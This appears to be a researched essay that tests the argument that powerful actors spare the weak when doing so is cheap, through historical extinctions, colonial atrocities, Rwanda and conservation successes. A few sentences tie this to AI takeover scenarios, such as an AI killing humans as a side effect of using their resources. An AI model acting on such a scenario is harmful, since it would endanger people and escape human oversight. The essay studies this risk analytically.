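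These animals had few advocates. They lived far from any city, and each had dozens of close relatives elsewhere, so they would have ranked near the bottom in systems that prioritize distinctive species. The environment department kept most of the monitoring results in internal reports, so the public didn't know the animals were dying out and could hardly campaign for them. Lumsden and a society of bat enthusiasts argued for the pipistrelle, but nobody argued for the melomys.

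Australian law didn't require anyone to prevent an avoidable extinction or to account for one. In August 2016, the national list of threatened species still showed all three animals as living. The government had published its first strategy with an explicit commitment to try to prevent extinctions only in 2015.

None of this shows that Australia would have refused to spend a billionth of its income. A billionth was $930 a year, and each species needed a few hundred times as much.

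### Three older losses

The great auk, the passenger pigeon and the thylacine are much more famous, but they are harder to judge.

The great auk was a large flightless seabird of the North Atlantic. In July 1785 the trader George Cartwright wrote in his journal that crews were spending whole summers on Funk Island, off Newfoundland, killing birds for their feathers. He warned that hardly any auks would be left unless somebody stopped the crews soon. Attempts to restrict the feather trade came too late or had too little effect, and the island's colony was gone by about 1800.

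A few great auks survived near Iceland. Fishermen killed the last known breeding pair on the island of Eldey in June 1844. The English naturalists John Wolley and Alfred Newton learned this in 1858 when they interviewed members of the crew. The fishermen had gone to Eldey because collectors, who were satisfied with stuffed birds, would pay for specimens. As the auk became rarer, each dead one became more valuable.

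The great auk is a doubtful example of a species that would have been easy to save. Leaving Funk Island alone in 1785 would have deprived Britain of some feathers, bait and fresh meat. But guarding a remote rock against passing ships would have been difficult, and sailors might have found the remaining colonies anyway.

North America once had billions of passenger pigeons. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio Senate decided that they didn't need protection, because no ordinary amount of killing could make a noticeable difference. Professional hunters then used the telegraph to find the nesting colonies and the railways to ship the birds to market. By the time Michigan's legislature took up a ten-year ban in 1897, almost none were left. The last one died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

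The passenger pigeon doesn't show whether powerful societies save species when doing so is cheap. While there were enough birds to save, most people with power over their fate didn't believe the species was in danger. The birds nested in enormous colonies that depended on huge areas of forest, so saving them would have meant ending the pigeon trade and leaving a good deal of land uncleared. The small captive flocks dwindled and died out, which suggests that a cheaper rescue wouldn't have worked.

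The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a striped marsupial about the size of a dog. In 1863 the naturalist John Gould predicted that settlers would exterminate it as Tasmania became more densely settled, as people had exterminated the wolf in Britain. Sheep owners wanted it exterminated, and between 1888 and 1909 the Tasmanian government paid 2,184 bounties for dead thylacines, at £1 for each adult.

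In 1928 an official advisory committee recommended a reserve for any remaining thylacines, but by then it may have been too late. The government gave the species full legal protection on 10 July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in Hobart's zoo 59 days later. A reserve in Tasmania's wet, thinly settled west, created while the bounty was still in place, would probably have cost little and had a fair chance of working. Ending the bounty would have saved the government money. The historian Robert Paddle has argued that disease also reduced the population.

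| Species | Danger known in time? | Small share of the society's means? | Would rescue have worked? | Cheaply saveable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bramble Cay melomys | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Forest skink | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Thylacine | Yes | Yes, before 1909 | Probably, before 1909 | Probably |
| Christmas Island pipistrelle | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Great auk | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Doubtful |
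| Passenger pigeon | Not by most | No | Probably not | No |

The melomys, the skink and probably the thylacine count against the popular claim that a low cost is enough for a powerful society to save a species. The thylacine's case is the simplest to explain because Tasmania's government was paying people to kill the animals and so had no reason to save them, even cheaply.

Australia had laws, lists and officials to protect animals like the rodent on a sandbank and the lizard in a national park, and it was spending far more on nature than either rescue would have cost. In the terms of the low-cost argument, it gave these species some positive weight, which may well have exceeded the cost of saving them. It lost them because their survival depended on particular officials who either had other views or didn't act in time.

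## Did powerful states save peoples when saving them was cheap?

Powerful states have usually acted too late to save most of a threatened people, even when their officials knew of the danger and helping would have taken few of their resources. But many of these disasters are poor tests of whether the powerful will save others when doing so takes few resources, because some of those in power wanted the victims gone. The clearest tests are the cases of the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, whom the British Crown left in slavery for two decades, and of Rwanda in 1994, where foreign governments could have saved tens of thousands of people but hardly tried until most of the victims were dead.

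Aboriginal Tasmanians (many of whom call themselves Palawa), Moriori and the Native peoples of California are alive today. For much of the twentieth century, scholars and schoolbooks wrongly called Aboriginal Tasmanians and Moriori extinct.

### Neglect, weak control and intent

A people can lose most of its members through neglect, when a government knows of the danger and could help but doesn't make the effort. It can also happen through weak control, when a government wants to protect a people but can't make its own settlers obey, or won't accept the political consequences of making them. In other cases, the powerful intend to destroy the people.

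Neglect and weak control test the low-cost argument directly. In cases of neglect, the people in charge don't choose to save a people even though it would cost little. In cases of weak control, they choose to because it costs little, but they don't carry out their choice, so the argument's fourth premise fails. Intentional killing is different, because a government that will pay to have people killed won't care how little it would cost to spare them. Christiano made the same exception for an AI that wants humans gone.

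In practice the three overlap. A minister in London might want a people to survive while a farmer in the colony wanted them dead, and the colony's governor might want both peace and land for sheep.

### Tasmania: an early warning that came late

When Britain founded a colony in Tasmania in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. By the mid-1820s settlers were turning the best hunting grounds into sheep runs, and the two sides were at war. George Arthur, the lieutenant-governor, declared martial law in the settled districts in 1828. In February 1830 he offered £5 for every Aboriginal adult captured alive and £2 for every child.

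That April, Arthur sent London a report on the violence. Sir George Murray, the minister responsible for the colonies, replied on 5 November 1830. He wrote that so many Aboriginal people had died that the whole race might soon become extinct. He warned that any policy openly or secretly aimed at this would leave "an indelible stain" on the British government's character. He urged Arthur to act with kindness and justice, but also approved of what Arthur had done so far.

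A letter took about four months to reach the colony, and Murray's government fell less than two weeks after he wrote this one. In the meantime Arthur had sent more than 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a human chain called the Black Line, which was meant to drive the Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. The usual estimate of its cost is about £30,000. The men captured two people and killed two others.

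George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, succeeded through negotiation. He travelled through the bush with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the survivors to give themselves up. The colony removed about 200 people and sent most of them to Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island in Bass Strait, where officials meant to make them Christian farmers. The £30,000 that Arthur spent on the Black Line would have come to about £150 for each person removed.

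Arthur's regret seems to have been sincere. *An Indelible Stain?* (Reynolds 2012) describes a remorseful letter that Arthur sent to the Colonial Office in 1833. So That We Remember's *April 6* quotes him calling the exiles a "noble minded race" and saying he was willing to make "almost any prudent sacrifice" to compensate them. In 1836 he instructed that they should want for nothing, so that they would not die out.

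The colony exiled 134 Aboriginal people to Wybalenna in the early 1830s, and only 47 remained in 1847, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Residence of the Aborigines, Flinders Island, by John Skinner Prout, 1846*. The museum attributes the deaths to poor living conditions, disease and neglect. In 1846 Walter Arthur, an Aboriginal man, and seven others petitioned Queen Victoria about how the settlement's superintendent treated them. The Colonial Office then recommended moving the remaining residents.

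The 47 survivors were 14 men, 23 women and 10 children. The government took them to Oyster Cove, a disused convict station south of Hobart. The University of Tasmania's *Oyster Cove* notes that officials recorded the return as a budgetary measure, although the exiles had been asking to go home all along.

### What would saving them have cost?

If good food, housing and medical care had cost £20 a year for each of the 200 exiles, the annual bill would have been £4,000, or about nine millionths of Britain's national income of around £450 million at the time. Britain could easily have paid that. But the exiles were dying mostly of lung diseases that doctors of the 1830s couldn't cure, so better care at Wybalenna might have slowed the deaths without stopping them.

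The best chance to save the Aboriginal Tasmanians came before the war, and it required land. Arthur came to think that the colony had made a fatal error by not signing a treaty at the beginning. A large reserve with good hunting, set aside before the war, would probably have saved many more people than any hospital on Flinders Island. Half of Tasmania was a tiny part of the British Empire, but it was the land settlers had crossed the world to get. Curthoys (2018), in *Colonialism and Catastrophe, 1830*, writes that any attempt to protect Aboriginal people infuriated settlers, who thought it violated their right to shape the colony.

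Weak control therefore explains only part of the disaster, since Arthur had plenty of control over his own troops. His surviving correspondence, more than 1,000 handwritten pages, shows him directing one offensive after another.

Many colonists also wanted the Aboriginal people dead. *So That We Remember* quotes the historian N. J. B. Plomley's judgment that most colonists in the 1820s were "extirpationists at heart". In March 1830 a magistrate named William Barnes warned Arthur that if the revenge killings didn't stop, the only option left would be "a general extermination". Murray ruled out extermination as a policy eight months later, from 10,000 miles away.

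When Truganini, a Nuenonne woman who had lived at both Wybalenna and Oyster Cove, died in 1876, the colony wrongly announced that the last Tasmanian Aborigine was dead. Other Aboriginal women had children who grew up on the islands of Bass Strait and in Tasmania itself, and today's Palawa are their descendants. As late as 1974, William Crowther repeated the mistake in the title of his paper on Oyster Cove, *The Final Phase of the Extinct Tasmanian Race 1847-1876*.

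### California: eighteen treaties and a war budget

In 1845, about 150,000 Native people and some 7,300 others lived in California. The United States took it from Mexico in 1848, as the gold rush was starting, and by 1860 the non-Native population had reached 362,000.

Congress sent negotiators to California's Native peoples without a clear policy. According to Kelsey's *The California Indian Treaty Myth*, senators couldn't agree whether California Indians had any legal claim to land. In September 1850 they approved three Indian agents without funding their salaries, and set aside $25,000 for treaties without providing anyone to negotiate them. The interior secretary therefore made the agents treaty commissioners. Their instructions were vague, and nobody answered when they asked whether to recognise any Indian title to land.

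In 1851 and early 1852, the three men signed 18 treaties with 119 communities. *Early California Laws and Policies Related to California Indians* (Johnston-Dodds, 2002) says the treaties reserved 7.5 million acres, or 7.5% of the state. The Mechoopda Indian Tribe, whose ancestors were party to one of the treaties, puts the figure at more than eight million acres.

California's politicians were appalled because some of that land held gold. A legislative committee complained that the treaties would give Indians "exclusive privileges" in mines that had been open to white men. In March 1852 the state assembly voted 35 to 6 to oppose the treaties, and the state senate voted 19 to 4. The US Senate considered the treaties in secret, rejected them on 8 July without a dissenting vote, and didn't lift the secrecy until 1905.

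Kelsey disputes the popular story that politicians conspired to hide the treaties. Senators routinely printed treaties in confidence, and at least two scholars consulted these in the 1880s and 1890s. In his view, senators believed that the Indians had no title and that the commissioners had exceeded their powers. The anthropologist Robert Heizer was harsher. In a passage that the Pechanga Band of Indians reproduces, he called the process "a farce from beginning to end" and suggested that everyone in Washington may have been going through the motions in a matter that didn't really concern them, which would make this a case of pure neglect.

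Here is what some of the choices cost.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for negotiating treaties | $25,000 |
| Goods that the commissioners ordered for the treaty communities | Nearly $1 million |
| Value of the reserved land at the usual federal price of $1.25 an acre | $9.4 million |
| Claims on the state for militia expeditions against Indians, 1850–59 | $1,293,179 |

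America's national income was then about $3 billion a year, so the reserved land was worth roughly 0.3% of one year's income, not counting the gold. That is small, but it's about 10,000 times the share of its income that Australia would have needed to spend in a year to save the Bramble Cay melomys.

The goods, at about $10 for each Native person in the state, cost much less than the land and less than the militia claims. The historian Benjamin Madley says in an interview for Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide* that governors called out or authorised 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861. These killed at least 1,342 people, and legislators raised up to $1.51 million to pay for them. That works out at up to about $1,100 for each known death. Congress later repaid about half of what the state claimed for the expeditions of 1854–59. Madley's *An American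 Genocide* puts total spending, including federal campaigns, at $1.7 million or more.

### How many people did the killers kill?

The demographer Sherburne Cook estimated that California's Native population fell from 150,000 in 1845 to 100,000 in 1850, 35,000 in 1860 and 20,000 in 1880. Madley counted between 9,492 and 16,094 killings by non-Indians from 1846 to 1873. About 30,000 Native people were left by 1873, so the killings he counted account for 8% to 13% of the decline since 1845. Disease and hunger killed most of the others.

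Gary Clayton Anderson, another historian, puts the number of killings far lower, at about 2,000. He argues that disease had already reduced the population to 35,000 by 1851, before most of the violence, and that what followed should be called ethnic cleansing. Ostler (2021), in *Denial of Genocide in the California Gold Rush Era*, checked the reports Anderson relied on and found that he had misread them. Anderson put the population of one northern region at 5,000, but the commissioner's numbers add up to more than 8,000, and the commissioner had left out several peoples. Anderson also missed a federal official's November 1852 estimate of 75,000 to 100,000 for the whole state. Ostler found no source for the figure of 2,000 killings. Anderson's population estimate looks much too low, and most of the collapse probably happened after the Americans arrived.

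Madley's other critics mostly accept that the killings happened but dispute the word "genocide". Alan Taylor thinks the word suggests a degree of organisation that governments of the 1850s didn't have. Michael Magliari would limit it to campaigns of extermination, which he agrees took place in parts of the north.

Ostler would also call many of the deaths from disease genocide, because settlers meant to take the land and could see that people without land, salmon or acorns would starve and fall ill. That may be a good reason to use the word. For the low-cost argument, though, wanting land and accepting the deaths that follow is closer to indifference than to intent. Soares expects an AI to kill people in the same way, as a side effect of using what they live on.

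Some Californians wanted extermination. Peter Burnett, the state's first governor, told the legislature in January 1851 that a war of extermination would continue "until the Indian race becomes extinct". He called this inevitable and said he regretted it. In 1859 a militia captain named Walter Jarboe told Governor John Weller that nothing short of extermination would rid the country of the Yuki people. Weller warned him not to wage war on a whole tribe, but let him continue for several months and then thanked him. Jarboe reported killing 283 warriors, and federal officers in the area said he was also killing women and children.

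Legislators also knew about the killing. In 1860 a committee of their own took testimony in Mendocino County and reported that there had been no war there, only a "slaughter of beings" who didn't resist. The committee's majority asked Washington for money and land, and asked the state to enforce its criminal laws. One member, Joseph Lamar, proposed instead to distribute Indians among white families as servants. The legislature then passed an act that made it easier to bind Native children and adults to white masters.

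Ratifying the treaties would probably have saved many people, but the government would have had to keep miners off the reserved land, and it had few soldiers in California. Its record on the smaller reservations it did create is discouraging. At one in Round Valley in 1859, as many as eight or ten people were dying each day from hunger and disease.

California's peoples nevertheless survived. Blakemore reports for History.com that the state now has the largest Native American population in the country and 109 federally recognised tribes. In 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom apologised to them and called what had happened a genocide.

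### Newfoundland: laws that no one enforced

The Beothuk of Newfoundland lived on salmon, seals and seabirds at the coast in summer and on caribou inland in winter. English fishermen gradually occupied the coast and the salmon rivers. The two groups rarely traded, and by the eighteenth century trappers and fishermen were shooting Beothuk in revenge for stolen gear.

Officials knew about this early. In 1768 the governor sent a naval officer, John Cartwright, up the Exploits River to find the Beothuk. Cartwright met none, but he guessed that 400 or 500 were left. The next year, Governor John Byron made killing the Beothuk a capital crime. Later governors repeated the order, but nobody is known to have been convicted under it. Newfoundland's governors were naval officers who sailed home each autumn, so the settlers had no governor present for more than half the year.

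Cartwright's brother George, the trader who warned that feather hunters were wiping out the great auk, told a House of Commons committee in 1793 that Britain should go further and reserve a stretch of coast for the Beothuk. Parliament didn't do it. A reserve would have meant giving up a few salmon stations, and one small warship could have patrolled the area in summer.

By the time officials tried harder, it was almost certainly too late. In 1811 a naval party under David Buchan reached a Beothuk camp on a frozen lake, but the meeting ended with two of his marines dead. A Beothuk woman named Shanawdithit later said that her people had numbered 72 that winter. She was starving when she came to the settlers in 1823. Colonists founded the Boeothick Institution in 1827 to make contact with the rest of her people, but it found nobody. Shanawdithit died of tuberculosis in St John's in 1829.

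No Beothuk community exists today. But Mi'kmaw oral history holds that some Beothuk joined neighbouring peoples, so even here "extinct" may be too strong.

### The Chatham Islands: twenty-one years of delay

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and followed an ancestral law that forbade killing. In late 1835, when some 1,600 or 1,700 Moriori lived there, about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived on a British ship and claimed the islands. The Moriori met in council and decided to keep their law and offer to share. The newcomers killed roughly 300 of them and enslaved the others.

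Britain had no authority over the Chatham Islands at the time of the massacre, so it was not in a position to stop it. But in 1842 the Crown made the islands part of New Zealand. Parliament had voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, and now British subjects were holding slaves on British soil. When Bishop George Selwyn visited in 1848, he counted 268 Moriori.

The government sent a resident magistrate in 1855, and for eight years he and his successor left the slavery in place. In 1862 Moriori elders wrote to the governor, Sir George Grey, to describe what had happened to their people and ask for their land back. Only 101 Moriori were left. The following year the magistrate proclaimed the slaves free. In 1870 a court awarded the Moriori less than 3% of the islands, on the grounds that the invaders had held the land by conquest since before British rule.

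A magistrate with a dozen constables might have cost £2,000 a year, about three millionths of Britain's national income. The colonial government had wars to fight elsewhere in New Zealand, and freeing the slaves in 1842 might have meant confronting several hundred armed men. By 1855 that excuse was weak, and when an official finally ordered an end to slavery, it ended without a war.

Moriori died of disease and despair as well as violence after 1835, and freedom wouldn't have protected them from measles. But their numbers fell by more than half between 1848 and 1862, and the Crown didn't free them in that time, though doing so would have taken little more than a signed order and some courage.

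Newspapers called Tommy Solomon, who died in 1933, the last of the Moriori. He had children, and about a thousand people now identify as Moriori in New Zealand's census. In 2020 the Crown signed a settlement with them that included an apology.

### Which of these rescues were cheap?

| People | Danger known in time? | Small share of the state's means? | Would rescue have worked? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
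| Aboriginal Tasmanians | By 1830, and locally earlier | Yes for Britain, no for the settlers | Probably before the war, doubtful at Wybalenna | Intent and weak control, then neglect |
| California's peoples | Yes | About 0.3% of a year's income, plus gold | For many of them | Intent in the state, neglect and weak control in Washington |
| Beothuk | By 1768 | Yes | Possibly, before about 1800 | Weak control |
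| Moriori | By 1855 at the latest | Yes | Probably, for most of those still alive | Neglect |

Only the Moriori clearly meet all four conditions for being cheap to save, and the Crown did eventually save them, after letting most of them die. The Beothuk come close, though nobody can be sure they would have used a reserve, since they avoided all contact. But the governors' orders show that they wanted the Beothuk to survive, though not enough to spend a winter in Newfoundland.

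Tasmania and California are more famous cases, but they are worse evidence for either side of the argument about AI. In each place, armed people who wanted the victims gone did much of the killing, and the land at stake was worth a great deal to them. Protecting the victims would have required little sacrifice from a distant government, but that counted for little because the government had to impose most of the sacrifice on voters or colonists.

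### Rwanda: how many could 5,000 soldiers have saved?

In April 1994 about 2,500 United Nations peacekeepers were in Rwanda under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire. They were overseeing a peace agreement between a government led by Hutu, the country's majority, and a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi, its largest minority. On 6 April someone shot down the president's plane. Hutu extremists took control and set out to kill the Tutsi and any Hutu who opposed them. They killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people in about three months.

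Extremists murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers at the start of the Rwandan genocide, and Belgium pulled out its troops. Two weeks into the killing, the UN Security Council voted to cut the UN peacekeeping force to a few hundred.

Dallaire said that with about 5,000 troops and permission to use them he could have prevented most of the deaths. In 1997 a panel of senior officers examined this claim. Feil (1998), in *Preventing Genocide*, drew on their discussions and concluded that a modern force of that size, arriving between 7 and 21 April, could have "significantly altered the outcome". Dallaire's plan called for five battalions. Two would fly into the capital, Kigali, secure it and silence the extremists' radio stations while a third moved down the east. The other two would then spread to the north-west and west. Several panel members objected that moving in stages left too much initiative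 to the two armies, and that a force that acted only against the genocide would seem to be helping the rebels. They wanted to land all 5,000 troops at once, with more helicopters, and stop violence by either side.

UN peacekeeping cost about $3.3 billion in 1994 for some 75,000 personnel, or around $45,000 each. At that rate, 5,000 troops would have cost roughly $225 million a year. American soldiers with helicopters and an airlift would have cost more, perhaps five times as much, but even that was only about 0.015% of US national income. Sending them would also have risked their lives, six months after 18 Americans had died in a battle in Somalia, and that risk probably mattered more to politicians than the money.

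The political scientist Alan Kuperman thinks that the 5,000 would have come too late. In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, he argues that an intervention ordered as soon as Western leaders knew of a nationwide genocide could have saved at most a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Early reports described a civil war centred on Kigali, so President Clinton couldn't have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April.
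2. By 21 April the killers had already murdered perhaps 250,000 people.
3. Stopping the killing across the country would have taken about 15,000 troops, with 26,550 tons of equipment.
4. At an optimistic 800 tons a day, flying all of this in would have taken 33 days, and about 40 with delays at each end.
5. Troops could have started work in the countryside before the last planes landed, and stopped the large massacres between 15 and 25 May.

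By then about 275,000 Tutsi would still have been alive. About 150,000 actually survived, so the force would have saved about 125,000. Kuperman estimated that a smaller force of 6,000, kept out of the areas where the two armies were fighting, would have saved about 100,000. Air power alone might have saved 75,000.

Alison Des Forges, who investigated the genocide for Human Rights Watch, rejected the first step. In *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000), she wrote that American officials knew within two days that extremists with a genocidal agenda had murdered Rwanda's legitimate leaders. She also thought Kuperman exaggerated how fast the killing went at first. Human Rights Watch has concluded that the United States and France were well informed, while other members of the Security Council had no sources in Rwanda and misjudged the crisis.

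A government that wanted to protect people had reason to send help once it knew about political murders in the capital, though Kuperman may be right that confirming a plan to kill every Tutsi in the country took longer.

They also disagree about how the killers would have reacted. One of Feil's panel members, who had been in Rwanda, thought the genocide began in earnest only when the extremists sensed that the world wouldn't respond. Kuperman expected news of an intervention to make them hurry to finish. Some evidence supports deterrence. About 450 peacekeepers stayed and protected thousands of people in Kigali, and Kuperman notes that the killers generally avoided large massacres in front of foreigners. He thinks they held back to keep foreign armies away, and would have had no reason to do so once an army was coming. Nobody tried such an intervention, so this part of the argument can't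 be settled.

Even if Kuperman is right about everything, outsiders could have saved 75,000 to 125,000 people at a very small cost for a rich country. He also accepts that they might have averted the genocide by reinforcing Dallaire a few months earlier, as Belgium had urged, with about 3,500 more good troops, armoured vehicles and authority to seize weapons. That would have been the cheapest rescue, but it would have required them to act before the genocide began.

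Although the killing was intentional, outside governments failed to stop it out of neglect, so Rwanda is a fair test of what distant, powerful governments will do for people they wish no harm. American leaders wanted the killing to stop, but not enough to take risks or hurry. War on the Rocks' *Beyond 'Do Something'* quotes Samantha Power's verdict that "American leaders did not act because they did not want to," which is a little too simple. Like the Australian extinctions, Rwanda can't show that these governments would have refused to give up a billionth of their income, about $7,300 for the United States.

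The Security Council voted for a larger force on 17 May. In The Foreign Service Journal (2019), an American diplomat recalls a meeting in Washington late that month where senior officials discussed what colour to paint the armoured personnel carriers. France sent its own troops in late June, and they saved thousands of people without losing a soldier. By the time the UN's new force had its men and vehicles, the rebels had won the war and the genocide was over.

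## When the powerful did preserve the weak, what moved them?

Rescuers have acted out of affection, religion, guilt, national pride and the hope of profit. In the rescues that worked, someone with influence wanted the people or animals to survive and could stop, or get round, whoever was harming them. A low cost helped but rarely decided whether they were saved. Britain's campaign against the slave trade lasted sixty years and may have cost nearly 2% of national income a year.

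### The bison and the taxidermist

Perhaps 30 million bison lived in North America in 1800. In 1889 William Temple Hornaday, a taxidermist at the national museum in Washington, could account for 1,091. Hide hunters had done most of the killing, and some officials approved. Columbus Delano, the interior secretary, wrote in the early 1870s that he wouldn't seriously regret the disappearance of the buffalo, given the effect this would have on the Indians who lived by hunting it. In 1874 Congress passed a bill that would have restricted the slaughter at very little cost, but President Grant let it die unsigned.

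When Hornaday realised how few bison were left, he went to Montana to shoot some for his museum. He expected the species to die out, and the museum needed good specimens while it could still get them. His party brought back about two dozen in 1886. He then began keeping live bison behind the museum, and in 1905 he helped found the American Bison Society.

By then a handful of ranchers had done the most important work by catching calves in the 1870s and 1880s and breeding them. Several of the herds belonged to Native people or to families with Native members. Some owners liked the animals, and some hoped to sell them or cross them with cattle. In 1902 Congress gave $15,000 to rebuild the herd in Yellowstone, where poachers had left about two dozen bison. A few years later it spent $40,000 on land and fences for a National Bison Range in Montana. That was just over a millionth of the country's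 income for the year. The society raised about $10,000 for the animals.

The government took the land for the bison range from the Flathead Reservation without the tribes' consent, and Congress gave it back only in 2020. By the time of the rescue, almost nobody gained from killing bison any more. The hide trade had run out of animals, cattle had replaced bison on the plains, and the army had finished its wars there. The society's wealthy eastern members were free to be nostalgic about the frontier.

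### How many species have people pulled back?

The bison's rescue is famous, so it is weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, tried to count the successes since 1993. They collected what was known about the most threatened birds and mammals and asked panels of experts how likely it was that each species would have died out if nobody had acted. The experts gave their estimates separately, saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revised their own. The study gives each count of prevented extinctions as a range. The low end counts species for which the panel's median probability of extinction without action was above 90%, and the high end counts those for which it was above 50%.

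By this method, Bolam and colleagues found that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions. Ten bird species and five mammal species died out in the same period, or probably did. Without conservation, 43 to 63 species would have died out instead of 15, so people saved 65% to 76% of the birds and mammals that would otherwise have disappeared.

That is a much better record than the Australian cases suggest. But birds and mammals are the animals people like best, and many of the rescued species are still in danger. The figures also depend on the opinions of specialists, some of whom have spent their careers on these animals and may overrate their own achievements.

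Roxburgh's *At least 28 extinctions have been prevented by conservation action* lists the Iberian lynx and Przewalski's horse among the survivors. Fewer than 100 lynx remained in Spain in 2002, and more than 2,000 now live there and in Portugal. One project backed by the European Union spent about €34 million on them over seven years, or about four millionths of Spain's income each year. European law protected the lynx, and it is also a beautiful cat that Spaniards could be proud of.

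Przewalski's horse survived because collectors wanted rare animals to show, though they hadn't set out to save the species. Around 1900, dealers caught foals in Mongolia for European estates and zoos. The owners wanted live animals to exhibit, and these could breed in captivity. The wild horses died out in the 1960s. About a dozen of the captured horses are ancestors of every Przewalski's horse alive today, and conservationists began returning their descendants to Mongolia in 1992.

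### Leaving people alone

India protects the people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, by forbidding anyone to go within five nautical miles of the island. Most guesses put the population between 50 and 200, and none of the islanders has immunity to common diseases from outside.

Indian officials had a terrible example nearby in the Great Andamanese, several thousand of whom lived on the islands around Port Blair when Britain founded a penal colony there in 1858. The colony's officials set up homes where they fed the Great Andamanese and tried to befriend them. Some of the officials meant well, but syphilis, measles and influenza spread among the people they brought together. The census counted 625 Great Andamanese in 1901 and 19 in 1961, and about 50 people belong to the group today.

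The Sentinelese briefly received the same treatment. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children to Port Blair to study them. All six fell ill and the couple died, so Portman sent the children home with presents. From 1967 Indian anthropologists visited with coconuts and other gifts, and in 1991 the islanders accepted some by hand. The government stopped the visits a few years later because the anthropologists had come to think that establishing friendly contact would be the worst outcome for the islanders.

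India has kept to this policy even though islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, and it punished no islanders for the killings. The policy requires some patrols and means giving up the use of a small forested island without a harbour. India has been less careful where more is at stake. In 2022 it approved a port, airport and new town worth about $9 billion on Great Nicobar, home of the Shompen, another isolated people who number a few hundred.

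Brazil's Indigenous agency, Funai, went further and kept others off the land of a single man in the state of Rondônia. Ranchers had massacred his community, and he refused all contact afterwards, even with other Indigenous people. No one learned his name, so outsiders called him the Man of the Hole, after the pits he dug inside his huts, or Tanaru, after a nearby river. Funai also left him tools and seeds, and he lived alone on the land for 26 years.

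Prensa Latina (2025) puts the area at more than 8,000 hectares, surrounded by soybean farms. If land there would sell for $5,000 a hectare once cleared, keeping it for him tied up about $40 million, or some 20 millionths of Brazil's yearly output. At a 5% return, that cost about a millionth of the country's output each year, for one person. Keeping the land couldn't preserve his people, since he was the last of them, so Funai was protecting a man and his wish to be left alone.

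After the last man of the Tanaru died in 2022, farmers who wanted the land broke into the place where Funai had buried him, according to Mongabay's *Brazil Supreme Court creates park to honor last man of the Tanaru* (2025). Brazilian law had no precedent for Indigenous land with no one living on it. In *Relatório de Destinação da Terra Indígena Tanaru*, Ribeiro, Guajajara and colleagues weighed several options for the court, including buying the land and listing it as heritage, and recommended a national park. Justice Edson Fachin approved the park in 2025 as reparation for the violence, with a centre to preserve the Tanaru people's memory.

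The park preserves a forest and a record, but no Tanaru will ever live there. It may still protect other isolated peoples, because farmers now have less reason to think that land becomes available once its inhabitants die.

### Britain's costly war on the slave trade

All of these rescues were cheap for the countries that funded them, whereas Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade was expensive. Africans as a people were in no danger of dying out, but the campaign shows how much a powerful state will give up for weaker strangers when its motive is strong.

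British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the empire's slaves. The Royal Navy chased other countries' slavers until the 1860s. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and break down its yearly economic cost from 1808 to 1867 as follows.

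| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade given up, with the supply of goods to slavers | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

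The printed total is 1.78%, although the rows add up to 1.95%. Either figure is nearly 20 million times a billionth.

The navy, the diplomats and the compensation together cost only 0.14%. Almost everything else is income that Britain would have earned by continuing to buy, sell and work slaves. Counting that income is right for the low-cost argument, because an AI that spared Earth would also mostly be giving up gains, though it seems odd to call the lost proceeds of a crime a sacrifice. Even the bottom row alone is half a million times as large as a billionth.

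Historians have argued for eighty years about why Britain abolished the slave trade. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that slavery helped Britain industrialise but was no longer useful in a world of free trade. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, thinks most people now accept this kind of economic explanation, but that it misses profound changes in British culture. In the same History Today feature, Gelien Matthews emphasises the revolts of the enslaved.

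Most specialists reject the idea that Britain was dropping a failing business when it chose abolition. The New York Review of Books lists eminent historians who reject it, although Drescher, its best-known critic, acknowledges in *Antislavery Debates* (2011) that a few still defend it. The sugar figures support Drescher, because they show that Britain was giving up a growing market. In the 35 years after abolition, output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while output in rival slave economies more than tripled.

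Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, points to strategy and reputation. By 1807 the British navy had beaten France at Trafalgar, so reform felt safer. British politicians also knew that the United States was about to ban slave imports and didn't want it to take the moral credit. This helps explain why Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, but it explains much less well why Britain kept campaigning against the trade for decades, quarrelling with France and the United States and fighting a short undeclared war against Brazil.

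Kaufmann and Pape think the motive was moral but had little to do with Africans. The campaign's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who believed that God would punish England for its corruption. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system, and they wanted to end slavery as part of reforming it. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) similarly finds that a sense of national complicity was crucial in getting Britons to petition and to boycott slave-grown sugar.

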